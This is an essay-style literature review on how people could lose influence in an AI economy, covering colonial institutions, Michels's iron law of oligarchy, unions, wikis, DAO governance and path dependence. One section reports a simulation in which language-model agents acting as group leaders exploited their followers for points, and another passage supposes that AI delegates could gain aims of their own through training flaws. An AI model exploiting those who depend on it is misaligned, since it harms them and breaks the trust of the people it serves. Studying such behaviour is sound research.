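Albouy (2012), in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, found that 36 of the 64 countries had death rates from other countries. Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, summarise one of his examples. Rates from western Mali apparently stood in for six other countries, some as far away as Angola and Uganda, although rates in neighbouring countries ranged from 78 to 2,004 deaths per 1,000 soldiers a year. (A rate can exceed 1,000 because the measure replaces every soldier who dies.)

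Albouy also objected to combining death rates for soldiers on campaign, labourers and bishops, who faced different risks. When he dropped the 36 countries and allowed for these differences, the link between mortality and institutions was no longer statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. Settler mortality can't serve as an instrument for institutions without that link.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012), in a reply with the same title, objected that Albouy had dropped almost 60% of the sample, including all of Latin America, despite plenty of information on European deaths there. They traced much of his result to a single extreme case, Gambia. When they excluded Gambia or capped the highest death rates, even Albouy's smaller sample gave estimates similar to the original ones. Capping seems reasonable, because a death rate of 500 per 1,000 would deter almost any settler,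 but it does not make the borrowed figures more accurate.

Economists remain divided. In spring 2024, Buchner and colleagues surveyed 352 experts, most of whom had cited the debate or related work. 38% sided more with the original authors, 51% more with Albouy, and the rest were neutral. But the respondents strongly agreed that institutions matter for development, so many of them seem to accept the conclusion but doubt the best-known evidence for it. Only about a tenth of the scholars invited because of their publications took part, and critics may have been more likely to respond.

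In October 2024, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics, and the presentation speech credited them with "solid evidence for a causal effect". Johnson's Nobel lecture, since revised as *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity* (Johnson, 2025), was about European mortality and colonial institutions. *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk* (DeLong, 2026) reports that the economist Jón Steinsson still teaches the laureates' 2001 paper because it is both incredibly strong and incredibly weak.

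Statisticians have also reanalyzed the data since the prize. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) could not reject settler mortality as a valid instrument, and *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) used a more flexible method and found nearly the same slope. Neither result answers Albouy's criticism of the death rates, because a better statistical method can't correct errors in the underlying data.

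### What settlers brought with them

The economist Jeffrey Sachs has long argued that tropical disease and climate directly keep countries poor. If the diseases that killed settlers still make people less productive, settler mortality affects income by a route other than institutions.

Acemoglu and colleagues answer that malaria and yellow fever mainly killed newcomers. Local troops serving with the British army in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000 a year, slightly below the rate for British troops in Britain. British troops in those colonies died at rates of 70 to 170. The estimate also holds when they control for present malaria and life expectancy. This is good evidence about adults, but malaria does serious harm to small children, which could affect schooling and family size for generations. In 2003, Sachs reported that malaria still predicted lower incomes after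 he controlled for institutions.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson also point out that, among the places Europeans colonised, those that were richest in 1500 are now relatively poor. Their geography hardly changed, so it can't easily explain the reversal. But Chanda, Cook and Putterman tracked the descendants of the people who lived there in 1500 instead of the places. According to the blog post *AJR for beginners*, they found no reversal for these descendants, since people whose ancestors came from thriving countries are still doing better.

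That finding fits a more damaging objection. Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) argue in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* that settlers brought their schooling and skills as well as their laws. Places with low settler mortality got both, so mortality can't show which of them made a country rich. They also object that common measures of institutions record what governments did, not what constrained them. A dictator who chooses to leave investors alone gets a good rating, even though the next one may choose differently.

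They make the same point about the two Koreas, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite as obvious evidence that institutions cause prosperity. South Korea pulled ahead under dictators and became a democracy in the late 1980s. Its economic rules did differ from the North's, but for decades those rules depended on what its rulers wanted.

Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson replied in 2014, using where Protestant missionaries had worked as a separate source of variation in schooling. The estimated effect of schooling then shrank to roughly what studies of individual earnings would predict, while the effect of institutions remained. This strengthens the case for institutions, but missionaries also brought printing presses and new organisations, so their presence may have affected income in ways other than through schooling.

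Hounyo's *Inference After Model Refutation* (2026) examines what can still be concluded if some of the historical instruments are invalid. In a sample of 80 countries, with settler mortality and two language measures as instruments, the effect of institutions stays positive whichever one or two of the instruments are dropped. The result depends mainly on the share of English speakers. In a larger sample with only the language measures, a standard test rejects the assumption that both are valid.

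If the remaining instruments are exactly valid, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the rule of law closes at least about half of the corresponding income gap across both samples. Whether it closes the whole gap depends on which historical argument one trusts. Glaeser's objection applies here too, since English probably spread with schools and trade as well as courts.

### Neighbours that resemble one another

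Nearby countries tend to have similar climates, histories and incomes, so 64 countries provide less information than 64 unrelated cases would. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulate 250 towns with two unrelated characteristics, each of which tends to be similar in nearby towns. A standard test should find a link between the two characteristics about 5% of the time, but it finds one in 38% of the simulations.

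An earlier paper by Kelly, also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, had raised this problem for 27 *persistence studies*, which trace present differences to the distant past. In *Persistence*, Voth (2020) replied that Kelly had tested the simplest regression in each study, which left out the study's controls for region and location. In a study of Protestantism and education in Prussia, for example, random noise did better than the real variable 56% of the time in the simplest regression, but only 1% of the time in the one with the most controls.

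Conley and Kelly's later paper largely avoids this objection because it uses regressions with full sets of controls. It also removes broad geographical patterns and adjusts for the remaining similarity between neighbours. Only 2 of 30 studies are then significant at the 5% level. In the settler mortality study, the coefficient falls by more than half and the p-value is 0.34, which means that a result at least this strong would occur about a third of the time even if there were no effect.

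Conley and Kelly add that an effect may exist even if the data can't show it. Their method could also remove a real effect, because if colonisation left good institutions in North America and bad ones in much of Africa, that difference is itself a broad geographical pattern. But then the 64 countries provide evidence from only a handful of separate regions.

Voth had considered the standard corrections sufficient. *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (Müller and Watson, 2024) has since shown that strong similarity between neighbours can produce false findings even with those corrections. Voth later helped publish software for Müller and Watson's tests, described in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026). Economists on both sides now seem to accept the general problem, though not that it invalidates most of the studies.

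Voth, citing work by Casey and Klemp, gives another reason the size of the effect is uncertain. If colonial institutions differed by two points and only one point of that difference survives today, the standard method attributes to that one point the income differences that two points built up over centuries. Correcting for this cuts the settler mortality estimate by 45%, from 0.94 to about 0.52, which would still be a large effect.

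### Forced labour in Peru and Java

Comparing neighbouring districts avoids many of the differences between countries. From 1573 to 1812, Spain made over 200 Indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to silver and mercury mines, under a system called the *mita*. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) compares districts on either side of the mita's old boundary. Households on the mita side now consume about 25% less, and more of their children are stunted.

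In Dell's explanation, Spain kept large landowners out of the mita districts because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside the boundary, landowners with secure property lobbied for roads, which also helped the people around them. A district was apparently better off with a powerful local elite than with its men taken away and nobody influential to speak for it, which does not fit a simple story about greedy elites.

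The statistical evidence for Peru has also become less certain. Conley and Kelly's corrections raise the p-value for the mita's effect to 0.19. But they tested only one of Dell's regressions, and a boundary comparison rules out some rival explanations, such as differences in national government.

Forced labour in Java had very different effects. From the 1830s, the Dutch colonial government made peasants grow sugar cane for a network of factories. *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2020) compares places near these factories with similar places where the Dutch could have built one. The places near the factories are now more industrial, better educated and richer. Villages that had to grow cane also have more schools than villages just outside the area that supplied a factory.

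Sugar cane has to reach a mill soon after harvest, so the Dutch invested in factories and transport close to the fields. The Peruvian mines took workers away and left little behind in their villages. Extraction can therefore have opposite local effects depending on what the people doing it need to build. The Java comparison does not show that Dutch rule was good for the island as a whole, because every village in it was under Dutch rule.

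An elite that relied on AI would also have to build infrastructure such as power stations and data centres. People nearby might benefit from cheaper electricity. But these facilities need few local workers, so there would be less reason to train people or build a town around them.

### Growth after democratisation

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy makes a country about 20% richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. Countries often democratise during economic crises, so an ordinary recovery could look like a benefit of democracy. The study therefore controls for earlier changes in income. It also uses regional waves of democratisation as an instrument, since a country is more likely to become a democracy when its neighbours do.

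Jiao (2026), in *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression*, rechecked the estimates based on these regional waves. The original study had found that democracy still had a positive effect after removing observations that fitted the model badly. Jiao shows that removing observations adds uncertainty, which this kind of check must correct for. With the correction, the effect is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, though there is little sign that democracy harms growth. Jiao did not recheck the study's other methods, which gave broadly similar results. A positive effect still seems more likely than not, but the 20% figure is far from settled.

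Democracy may raise growth because, as Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find, democracies invest more, send more children to school and have less unrest. If AI did most skilled work, the extra schooling would matter less for growth, and democracy might lose part of its economic advantage over dictatorship while keeping its value for citizens.

### China's growth without political competition

China is the most obvious problem for the claim that prosperity needs inclusive politics. By official figures, income per person has grown more than twentyfold since 1978, under a single party that allows no organised opposition. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Nations Fail* that extractive states can grow for a while by copying foreign technology and moving people into more productive work, as the Soviet Union did. Unless China's politics opened up, they expected its growth to run out, probably once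 it reached the living standards of a middle-income country.

China's growth has slowed from about 10% a year in the 2000s to about 5%. But its income per person is now close to the World Bank's high-income threshold, and most theories predict slower growth once a country has less left to copy from richer countries. Acemoglu and Robinson gave no date by which growth should end, so almost any slowdown can count in their favour.

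China also fits badly with their vicious and virtuous circles. They expect its mix of open markets and closed politics to be unstable, but it has lasted for nearly fifty years. Glaeser and colleagues have an easier explanation: dictators sometimes choose good policies. This does not explain why China's rulers chose them when many other dictators did not.

Acemoglu and Robinson can fairly reply that China grew because its economic rules became more inclusive, letting farmers keep more of what they produced and private firms compete. These reforms benefited the Communist Party because hundreds of millions of people could do productive work. China is therefore weak evidence that a government would keep sharing gains with people whose work it did not need.

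### What the theory can still contribute

These studies mostly try to explain income, whereas gradual disempowerment is about influence. People in China became much richer without gaining the power to replace their rulers. An AI economy could likewise be very rich on average while most people had no say in it. Even if the estimate of 0.94 for the effect of institutions on income were exactly right, it would not measure how much influence people would keep.

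The dispute matters more for whether an extractive AI elite would eventually ruin its own economy. If bad institutions are the main cause of poverty, such an elite might weaken itself as people stopped investing and inventing. If settler colonies prospered mostly because of their skilled people, and AI can supply those skills, output could stay high even without good courts or parliaments, and economic failure would be less likely to end the elite's rule. If climate and disease mostly explain which colonies prospered, the colonial record is even less useful for predicting what would happen, because diseases such as malaria don't affect software.

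Several mechanisms do not depend on the cross-country estimates. The evidence from Chile's secret ballot and Indonesia's mayors, for example, does not use settler mortality. Rulers can also have good reason to block a technology that threatens them, even if such rulers explain little of the gap between rich and poor countries. If the estimates are wrong, that would undermine only the claim that these mechanisms account for most of that gap.

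Acemoglu and colleagues also give an explanation for why extractive institutions persist that doesn't depend on settler mortality data. Building courts and other limits on government is costly, while a new ruler who inherits the means of extraction can simply use them. Sierra Leone's governments did this with the marketing board they inherited from colonial rule. A government that built an AI surveillance system for a limited purpose would leave its successors the same temptation. They might find the system easier to use than a marketing board, because the board needed farmers who were willing to grow cocoa.

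## Why leaders of democratic organizations become entrenched

Planters, paramount chiefs and colonial officials ruled people who had not chosen them, but leaders can also become hard to remove in organizations whose members elect them and are free to vote them out. The sociologist Robert Michels made the best-known case for this in a 1911 book on political parties. He had worked for Germany's Social Democratic Party, then the largest and richest socialist party in the world. The party demanded democracy for Germany, but Michels thought a few officials ran the party much as conservatives ran theirs. He called this tendency the *iron law of oligarchy* (rule by a few).

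People without wealth gain de facto power mainly through unions and parties. If members lose control as these organizations grow, they lose influence even while employers and governments still need them.

### From delegate to leader

In *Oligarchy*, a long extract from that book, Michels first argues that large organizations need delegates, because ten thousand members can't meet regularly or settle every dispute themselves. At first the members allow delegates very little freedom. In an early league of Italian farm workers, the head needed four fifths of the votes to be elected, and nobody could negotiate wages without a mandate that every member had signed. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that each would learn enough bookkeeping to take over. Some early English unions filled such posts by rotation or by lot.

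These methods fail once the work requires legal knowledge and skill in public speaking. The organization then begins to train specialists. The Social Democrats opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 found posts in it straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual work.

Leaders gain further advantages in office. *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* lists superior knowledge, control of the party's newspapers, and practice in speaking and writing. Michels adds that experienced politicians know how to word a motion so that a hostile meeting votes their way. Members can still dismiss their leaders, but nobody else could do the job at short notice, and leaders remind them of this by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in Italy's parliament gave up their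 seats after a quarrel with party members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

Meanwhile, members stop monitoring their leaders. Michels thought most were glad that someone else did the work. He estimated that between a thirtieth and a tenth of a party's voters joined it, and far fewer went to meetings. Officials who face little scrutiny decide more on their own, which gives them more experience and makes them still harder to replace.

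Michels thought no large organization could avoid entrenched leaders, so his iron law describes a single bad steady state rather than a trap in which a better steady state also exists.

### Whether leaders also change the goals

Michels also claimed that leaders come to value the organization above its aims. A worker who has become a salaried official would be ruined if the government banned the party, so the official avoids anything that might provoke a ban. Michels later used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War.

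Tolbert and Hiatt's *On Organizations and Oligarchies* gives the example of the March of Dimes, an American movement that raised money for polio research from the 1930s. By the time scientists developed a vaccine in the 1950s, the movement had full-time staff and long-term contracts for its premises. It took up the fight against birth defects instead of disbanding. The staff clearly stood to benefit from this decision, but the volunteers may have welcomed it too.

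The two claims need separate evidence, because a small clique may do what the members want. Max Weber, Michels's mentor, objected in a 1910 letter that powerful organizations are not always conservative and that leaders' interests need not conflict with members'. Later critics argued that most German workers wanted better living conditions more than a revolution, in which case leaders who quietly gave up on revolution were doing what their members wanted.

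Michels also expected members to rule directly, a standard that any large organization with representatives fails by definition. In *Union Democracy*, Strauss (1991) proposes the more useful test of whether members can oppose and replace their leaders without great personal sacrifice.

### Printers who kept two parties

The International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union, passed that test for decades. Two parties competed for its offices, and control changed hands fairly often. Lipset (1988) recalls first writing about the union as a student in 1943, because it seemed to contradict Michels. He, Martin Trow and James Coleman later surveyed its New York members, including a basic sample of 434 men, for the 1956 book *Union Democracy*.

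They explained the union's democracy partly by its rules. Members could call referendums, so leaders did not fully control the agenda. Members also elected officers directly, instead of through delegates whom the leaders might win over. Officers earned little more than printers, so they did not lose much income if they lost an election. Printers also worked odd hours and spent much of their free time together, so they talked about union politics and kept an eye on the leadership while socializing.

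This disproves the claim that oligarchy is inevitable, but one union isn't enough to show which of these conditions mattered most. According to AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, a summary of the book, the book's statistical analysis mostly compares factors two at a time. Research on worker cooperatives points to some of the same conditions, such as small differences in pay. Strauss notes that the printers did badly on another measure of democracy, access for women and minorities. A tightly knit group may be good at both watching its leaders and excluding outsiders.

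The printers' history suggests that a large organization can have a better steady state. An established opposition party trains people who can take over, so no leader is indispensable. But the printers came to accept organized opposition through unusual events in their union's past, and a union that starts with a single group in charge may never accept it.

### Reform from above

In *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, Voss and Sherman (2000) asked whether unions that had drifted from their earlier aims could return to them. They studied 14 local branches of three American unions in northern California. Most branches concentrated on contracts and grievances for existing members, but about a third had changed course, putting more staff into recruiting workers and running public campaigns against employers.

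Voss (2013), in *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission*, explains that the change required three things together: staff with experience in other social movements, money and organizers from the parent union, and a crisis that brought in new leaders. In every fully transformed branch, at least half the staff came from outside the membership.

This is good evidence that organizations can recover lost goals, but not that their members can recover lost control. Many members resisted the new approach, and some branches became more ambitious partly because the parent union took them over and installed leaders who supported the change.

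### What happens as wikis grow

*Laboratories of Oligarchy* is the largest test. Shaw and Hill studied 683 wikis, which are websites that volunteers write together. All ran on the same commercial host, Wikia, and they had a record of every edit from 2004 to 2010. Wikis are a hard test of Michels's theory because the software allows any number of administrators and adding one takes no extra resources.

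A wiki's administrators can delete pages and block users. Shaw and Hill tested whether growing wikis became less likely to appoint new administrators, and whether existing administrators did more of the editing on pages about rules and policy. To test for a conflict of goals, they counted how often administrators undid edits by experienced contributors, a measure that excludes most vandalism and spam. The estimates hold the wiki's age and activity constant.

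| Outcome per week | Coefficient on log membership | With ten times as many members |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of adding an administrator | −0.210 | 38% lower |
| Administrators' edits to policy pages | 0.025 | 6% more |
| Experienced contributors' edits undone by administrators | 0.045 | 11% more |

When a wiki's membership grows about 2.7-fold (one log unit), its odds of adding an administrator fall by 19%. The other two effects are tiny. Shaw and Hill's coefficients imply that 1% more members means 0.025% and 0.045% more of these edits, roughly a hundred times less than the 3% and 5% they state in the text of their draft. They acknowledge that in a typical wiki the effects amount to fractions of an edit per week.

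These findings moderately support the structural claim, since wikis become slower to admit new people to formal power as they grow. The evidence on goals is much weaker. The last effect is small and shows only that administrators disagreed with experienced contributors about what belonged on a page. The administrators may have been defending what most members wanted.

### Organizations where votes are for sale

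*Decentralized autonomous organizations* are a newer test case. They manage software and often large funds on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Token holders can usually vote on proposals, normally with more votes the more tokens they hold.

Michels argued that members can't keep up with an organization's business as it grows. Tchuente (2026), in *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, looks for the point where this happens, using quarterly records from 135 decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) between 2020 and 2022. Up to about 9.4 proposals a quarter, 10% more proposals came with about 11% more active voters. Above that level, they came with only about 6% more, so participation still grew, but more slowly than the number of proposals.

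The breakpoint is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 34 proposals. The estimate also isn't causal, since a dispute could produce both extra proposals and extra voters. And growth could slow without any fatigue, because Tchuente counts everyone who voted at least once in a quarter. As proposals accumulate, the people attracted by the next one are more likely to have voted already.

Voting power in decentralized autonomous organizations is concentrated. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran et al., 2026) examines 48 of these organizations with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. In organizations that require holders to register to vote, only 21% of eligible tokens were registered on average.

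Some rules meant to protect these organizations concentrated power further. To discourage outsiders from buying tokens just before a vote, as one buyer did in the lending organization Aave, some organizations make voters lock up their tokens. Curve, for example, gives full voting power only to holders who lock their tokens for four years. Many holders prefer to give their tokens to Convex, a service that locks them up, passes on most of the profits and keeps the votes. Convex ended up with 53% of the voting power in Curve. Allowing holders to delegate their votes also often concentrated power, but not in the one organization that let them divide their votes among several delegates.

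These figures are weak evidence of how power becomes concentrated in parties or states. Party members start with one vote each, whereas the largest token holders may have bought the most tokens at the start. Elites in states usually have to buy influence indirectly. Unhappy token holders can also sell their tokens and leave, which citizens can't do. The findings about effort are more relevant, because reading a proposal takes as long whether or not the reader paid for the vote. Convex's customers knowingly gave up their say for income and convenience, which is close to what Michels thought party members did.

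### Cheap expertise for members and for leaders

Michels saw education as a partial remedy, because educated members can better judge what their leaders do. AI could provide some of that ability much faster than schools. An assistant could check the accounts, compare a wage agreement with others in the industry, or point out that a motion was worded to mislead. The Italian farm workers' rule that anyone could inspect the books would again be useful to members who had never learned bookkeeping.

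In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) used language models to infer token holders' priorities from online discussions, then compared these with their delegates' behaviour. Holders had often delegated to people who did not share their priorities. Messias and Ide partly blame websites that rank delegates by voting power, since those at the top attract still more votes. A tool that matched members with like-minded candidates could help break this loop.

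AI might also make leaders easier to replace. If it helped challengers quickly master the organization's files, leaders' threats to resign would carry less weight. But AI assistants can examine only what leaders disclose, and members who discover a problem still need an alternative to vote for, such as the printers' opposition party.

Leaders would benefit from cheap expertise too. In a typical factory branch that Strauss describes, about 3% of members attend meetings. Leaders are kept in check mostly by a small core of activists, who do much of the union's unpaid work and could lead an opposition. Leaders tolerate these activists partly because they can't run the union alone. If AI handled grievances and wrote the newsletters, leaders could manage without these volunteers and without paid staff who might disagree with them. But with fewer salaried officials, fewer people's incomes would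 depend on the organization's survival, which might make it less likely to abandon its aims.

Members might also let AI monitor their leaders for them. If everyone's assistant read the reports and voted, turnout could be nearly total even if few members paid attention. Whoever configured the assistants would have the advantage that party newspapers gave the officials Michels described. If most members used the same model, they would also miss the same things.

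In that case, AI systems would themselves be the delegates. The structural half of Michels's argument applies to them fairly well, because they would know more than the members, and the members' dependence on them could be hard to undo. His argument about goals applies less easily, because it relies on officials' salaries and status. AI systems would have to acquire aims of their own in some other way, for example through flaws in their training.

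### AI agents that choose their leaders

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, October 2026) reports ten simulations in which AI agents could form groups and lead one another. Each simulation had 30 agents, all running the language model GPT-6 Luna. An agent on its own loses 1 point per round. A group loses 1 point in total, split equally among its members, but every member except the leader loses another 0.6 per round by giving up control. The leader can also take 0.4 per round from any member. Members stay for five rounds, and then all those the leader has taken points from leave.

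Joining an honest group pays only if it has at least three members. In a group of two, a follower would pay 0.5 and lose 0.6, which is worse than being alone. There is also an upper limit, because the larger the group, the less the leader suffers when someone leaves. If one member leaves a group of *m*, everyone else's share of the cost rises by

1/(*m* − 1) − 1/*m* = 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)).

When a member leaves, the leader loses 0.17 per round in a group of three but only 0.01 in a group of ten. In the underlying model, play continues after each round with a probability of 99%. Exploiting one member gains the leader about 1.96 on average before the member can leave. If nobody replaces that member, the leader later loses about 2.26 in a group of seven and 1.70 in a group of eight. The threat of leaving therefore deters leaders from exploiting members only in groups of up to seven, so 30 agents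 would need at least five groups.

Every simulation had periods with two or more groups of three to seven members, 117 of 200 periods in total, but the agents did not settle into that arrangement. Some groups grew to as many as 14 members, lost those whom their leaders had exploited, and then formed again. In the half of the simulations that began with one leader in charge of everyone, leaders took 104.4% of the gains from sharing costs, so their followers did slightly worse than they would have alone. When all agents started out independent, leaders took 91.9%.

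Exploited members always left, but exploitation continued because leaders could often replace them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave 1,988 of the leaders' decisions to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol. It chose to exploit additional members in 41.8% of these cases, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Where only Sol chose exploitation, its explanations mostly mentioned that new members would arrive, while Luna's mostly mentioned the higher costs after members left. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions.

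The game left out most of what protected the printers from entrenched leaders. Followers could not vote a leader out or see whom else the leader had exploited. They could only leave, but that was enough to prevent the lasting rule by a few that Michels described, since no leader kept a large group for long. Party members can leave about as easily as these agents could, but most citizens have no other country to move to.

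## How early choices become hard to reverse

An outcome is *path dependent* when it depends on earlier choices and not just on present conditions. Puffert's *Path Dependence* introduces the idea with railway gauge, the distance between the rails, which is 4 feet 8½ inches on more than half of the world's railway routes. Horses pulled coal carts on tracks of that width near Newcastle more than two hundred years ago. George Stephenson had worked with those tracks and kept their width when he built some of the first modern railways. Later railways copied it so that trains could run on neighbouring lines, although most engineers have favoured a wider gauge. No elite keeps this gauge in place, and hardly anyone would object if every railway could change it overnight for free.

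If people came to rely on AI in this way, they could lose influence even though nobody had planned it or gained much from it.

### Ten against seven

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard model. Two options, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time, in random order, and each choose one option permanently. Suppose half of the users value A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 7. Each user who adopts an option adds 1 to its value for everyone who comes later, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or because there are more people to share files with. Economists call this *increasing returns*.

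| A's lead in users | How much more A is worth to those who prefer A | How much more A is worth to those who prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 50 | 53 | 47 |

At first everyone follows their own taste, so each new user is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. When A leads by 3, people who prefer B are indifferent between the two, and we assume they still take B. When A leads by 4, they take A too. From then on every new user chooses A and adds to its lead. The same happens in reverse if B gets 4 ahead.

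Each option has an even chance of winning. The contest ends after 16 users on average, and in one case in eight the first four users are all the same type and decide it. Millions of later users may then live with the result. This is *lock-in*, a state in which leaving an earlier choice costs more than anyone is willing or able to pay. When A leads by 4, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would bring back the users who prefer B. When A leads by 50, the subsidy would have to exceed 47.

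The result depends on whether each new user raises or lowers an option's value. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the article, uses hydroelectric power as a contrasting example, since it gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If each user lowered an option's value by 1, neither option could get more than 4 users ahead, and the two would share the market about equally regardless of the order in which users arrived.

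With increasing returns, the better option can lose. If the users who prefer B valued A at 9 instead of 7, A would be better on average and would need a lead of only 2 to win, but B would win one time in three.

Even users who agree with one another can choose badly. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to everyone at the start and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Each newcomer chooses A because it is worth more at the time. But after 90 adoptions A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 if users had chosen it instead.

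### Whether the wrong keyboard won

The most famous alleged case is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters so that his machine's typing bars would jam less often. In a 1985 article, the economic historian Paul David explained why the layout outlived that machine. Typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY first, so offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. August Dvorak's 1930s layout was supposedly much faster, but it never caught on.

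The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reject the QWERTY keyboard as an example of market failure. They had shown in 1990 that the claims for Dvorak's layout relied on dubious experiments, and they cited other studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. At the lower figures, retraining typists would hardly pay for itself. However, Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation about the typing schools. QWERTY may well have become the standard by chance, but the resulting loss seems to have been small.

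Liebowitz and Margolis's more general objection is that an early choice can last without anyone having made an avoidable mistake. Someone who once parted their hair on the left may do so for life and be no worse off. A choice may also turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. They think path dependence challenges standard economics only if people missed a better outcome that was known and achievable. They expect this to be rare, because someone could usually make money by preventing it. In Arthur's second example, the owner of B could sell it below cost to the first users and raise the price later.

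Defenders of path dependence reply that people seldom know early on which option will turn out better, and that nobody owns a track gauge or a keyboard layout. They can also point to Britain's railways, which carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Research by Peter Scott, summarised by Puffert, found that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But many of the wagons belonged to the coal mines, and the railways had to carry them at set rates or compensate their owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the mines and the railways.

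Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that changing the ownership rules earlier might have cost more than it saved, and Scott did not calculate whether it would have. That question matters more for deciding whether a government should intervene than for explaining why the wagons lasted so long.

### Why politics should be worse

Douglass North applied Arthur's reasoning to institutions in 1990. New rules are expensive to set up, people learn to work with the existing ones, and the organizations that form are suited to those existing rules. In North's example, if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) compares the codes and information channels that an organization needs to long-lasting machinery.

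In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) argues that lock-in should be more common in politics than in markets, and harder to escape. People who dislike their country's pension system can't easily switch to another, the way customers can leave a firm with a bad product for its competitor. It is also harder in politics to tell which policy caused a bad result. The drawbacks of changing a policy come before the next election, while the benefits often come after it. In 1981 President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend political capital on a pension shortfall expected in 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem". Politicians also deliberately make rules hard to change so that their opponents can't undo them.

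Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the owner of a better technology can overcome lock-in by patenting it and selling it below cost to the first users. This remedy is mostly missing in politics because nobody can patent a better constitution. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledge that less is known about path dependence outside markets.

Pierson's evidence that political organizations last is less convincing as evidence of lock-in. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population. Only 10 of the 40 founded before 1900 were still that large about a century later, and an association can survive without lock-in if its members like it.

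An early event can also matter because it provokes a reaction. *Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney, 2000) distinguishes self-reinforcing sequences, in which an arrangement keeps reproducing itself, from *reactive sequences*, in which each event causes a different one. For example, Russia's defeat in the Crimean War led to industrialization and then to revolution. Mahoney also requires a path to begin with an accident that earlier conditions can't explain, according to passages quoted in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012). It is debatable whether Russia's defeat qualifies.

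Reactive sequences are a reason to doubt that reliance on AI would only deepen. The AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterms, for instance, provoked a backlash in both parties. A serious failure of an AI system in a hospital or tax office could do the same.

### Telling lock-in from power

Pierson also counts as path dependence a process in which people with authority use it to change the rules and gain more authority. He notes that its source is quite distinct from the ones Arthur and North describe. This process ends only when power shifts, whereas lock-in ends when switching becomes easy or someone coordinates it. Britain's government could move the country towards metric units because the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at the same time. Coordination would not have ended South Africa's Colour Bar, because white workers and employers gained from it and would have refused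 to give it up even if the change had taken no effort to organise.

An arrangement can last because replacing it costs too much, which is lock-in, or because a powerful group benefits from it. In principle, researchers could distinguish the two by offering everyone a free and simultaneous switch and seeing who objects. In practice, they can look at what happens when switching gets cheaper. If the arrangement survives and some group is spending money to defend it, power is the more likely explanation. They can also look at what happens when the people in charge change, though survival alone doesn't establish lock-in. Sierra Leone's marketing board survived independence because it enriched the new rulers. The evidence for lock-in is stronger when new rulers would gain from abolishing an arrangement but keep it because replacing it costs too much.

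Many real cases involve more than one obstacle. Nationalisation put Britain's railways and coal mines under a single owner, which made it easier to coordinate replacing the wagons. But it also ended the mine owners' rights over the wagons, so this case can't show which obstacle mattered more. Lock-in can also give a company the power to preserve it. Nobody owns the options in Arthur's model, but a company that owned the winning one would have both the money and the motive to keep switching expensive.

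### Agencies that can't take the work back

AI could create increasing returns much as railways did. If courts, insurers and hospitals let AI systems handle their correspondence, an office with human clerks would take days to answer messages that others answer in seconds. That office might have good reasons to prefer human clerks, but keeping them would become harder with each further office that switched.

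An organization that adopts AI can also lose the skills it would need to reverse that choice, even if no other organization uses AI. People learn to judge difficult cases by first handling easy ones. American firms already seem to be hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. If that continues, fewer people will later know the work well enough to check an AI system or take over from it.

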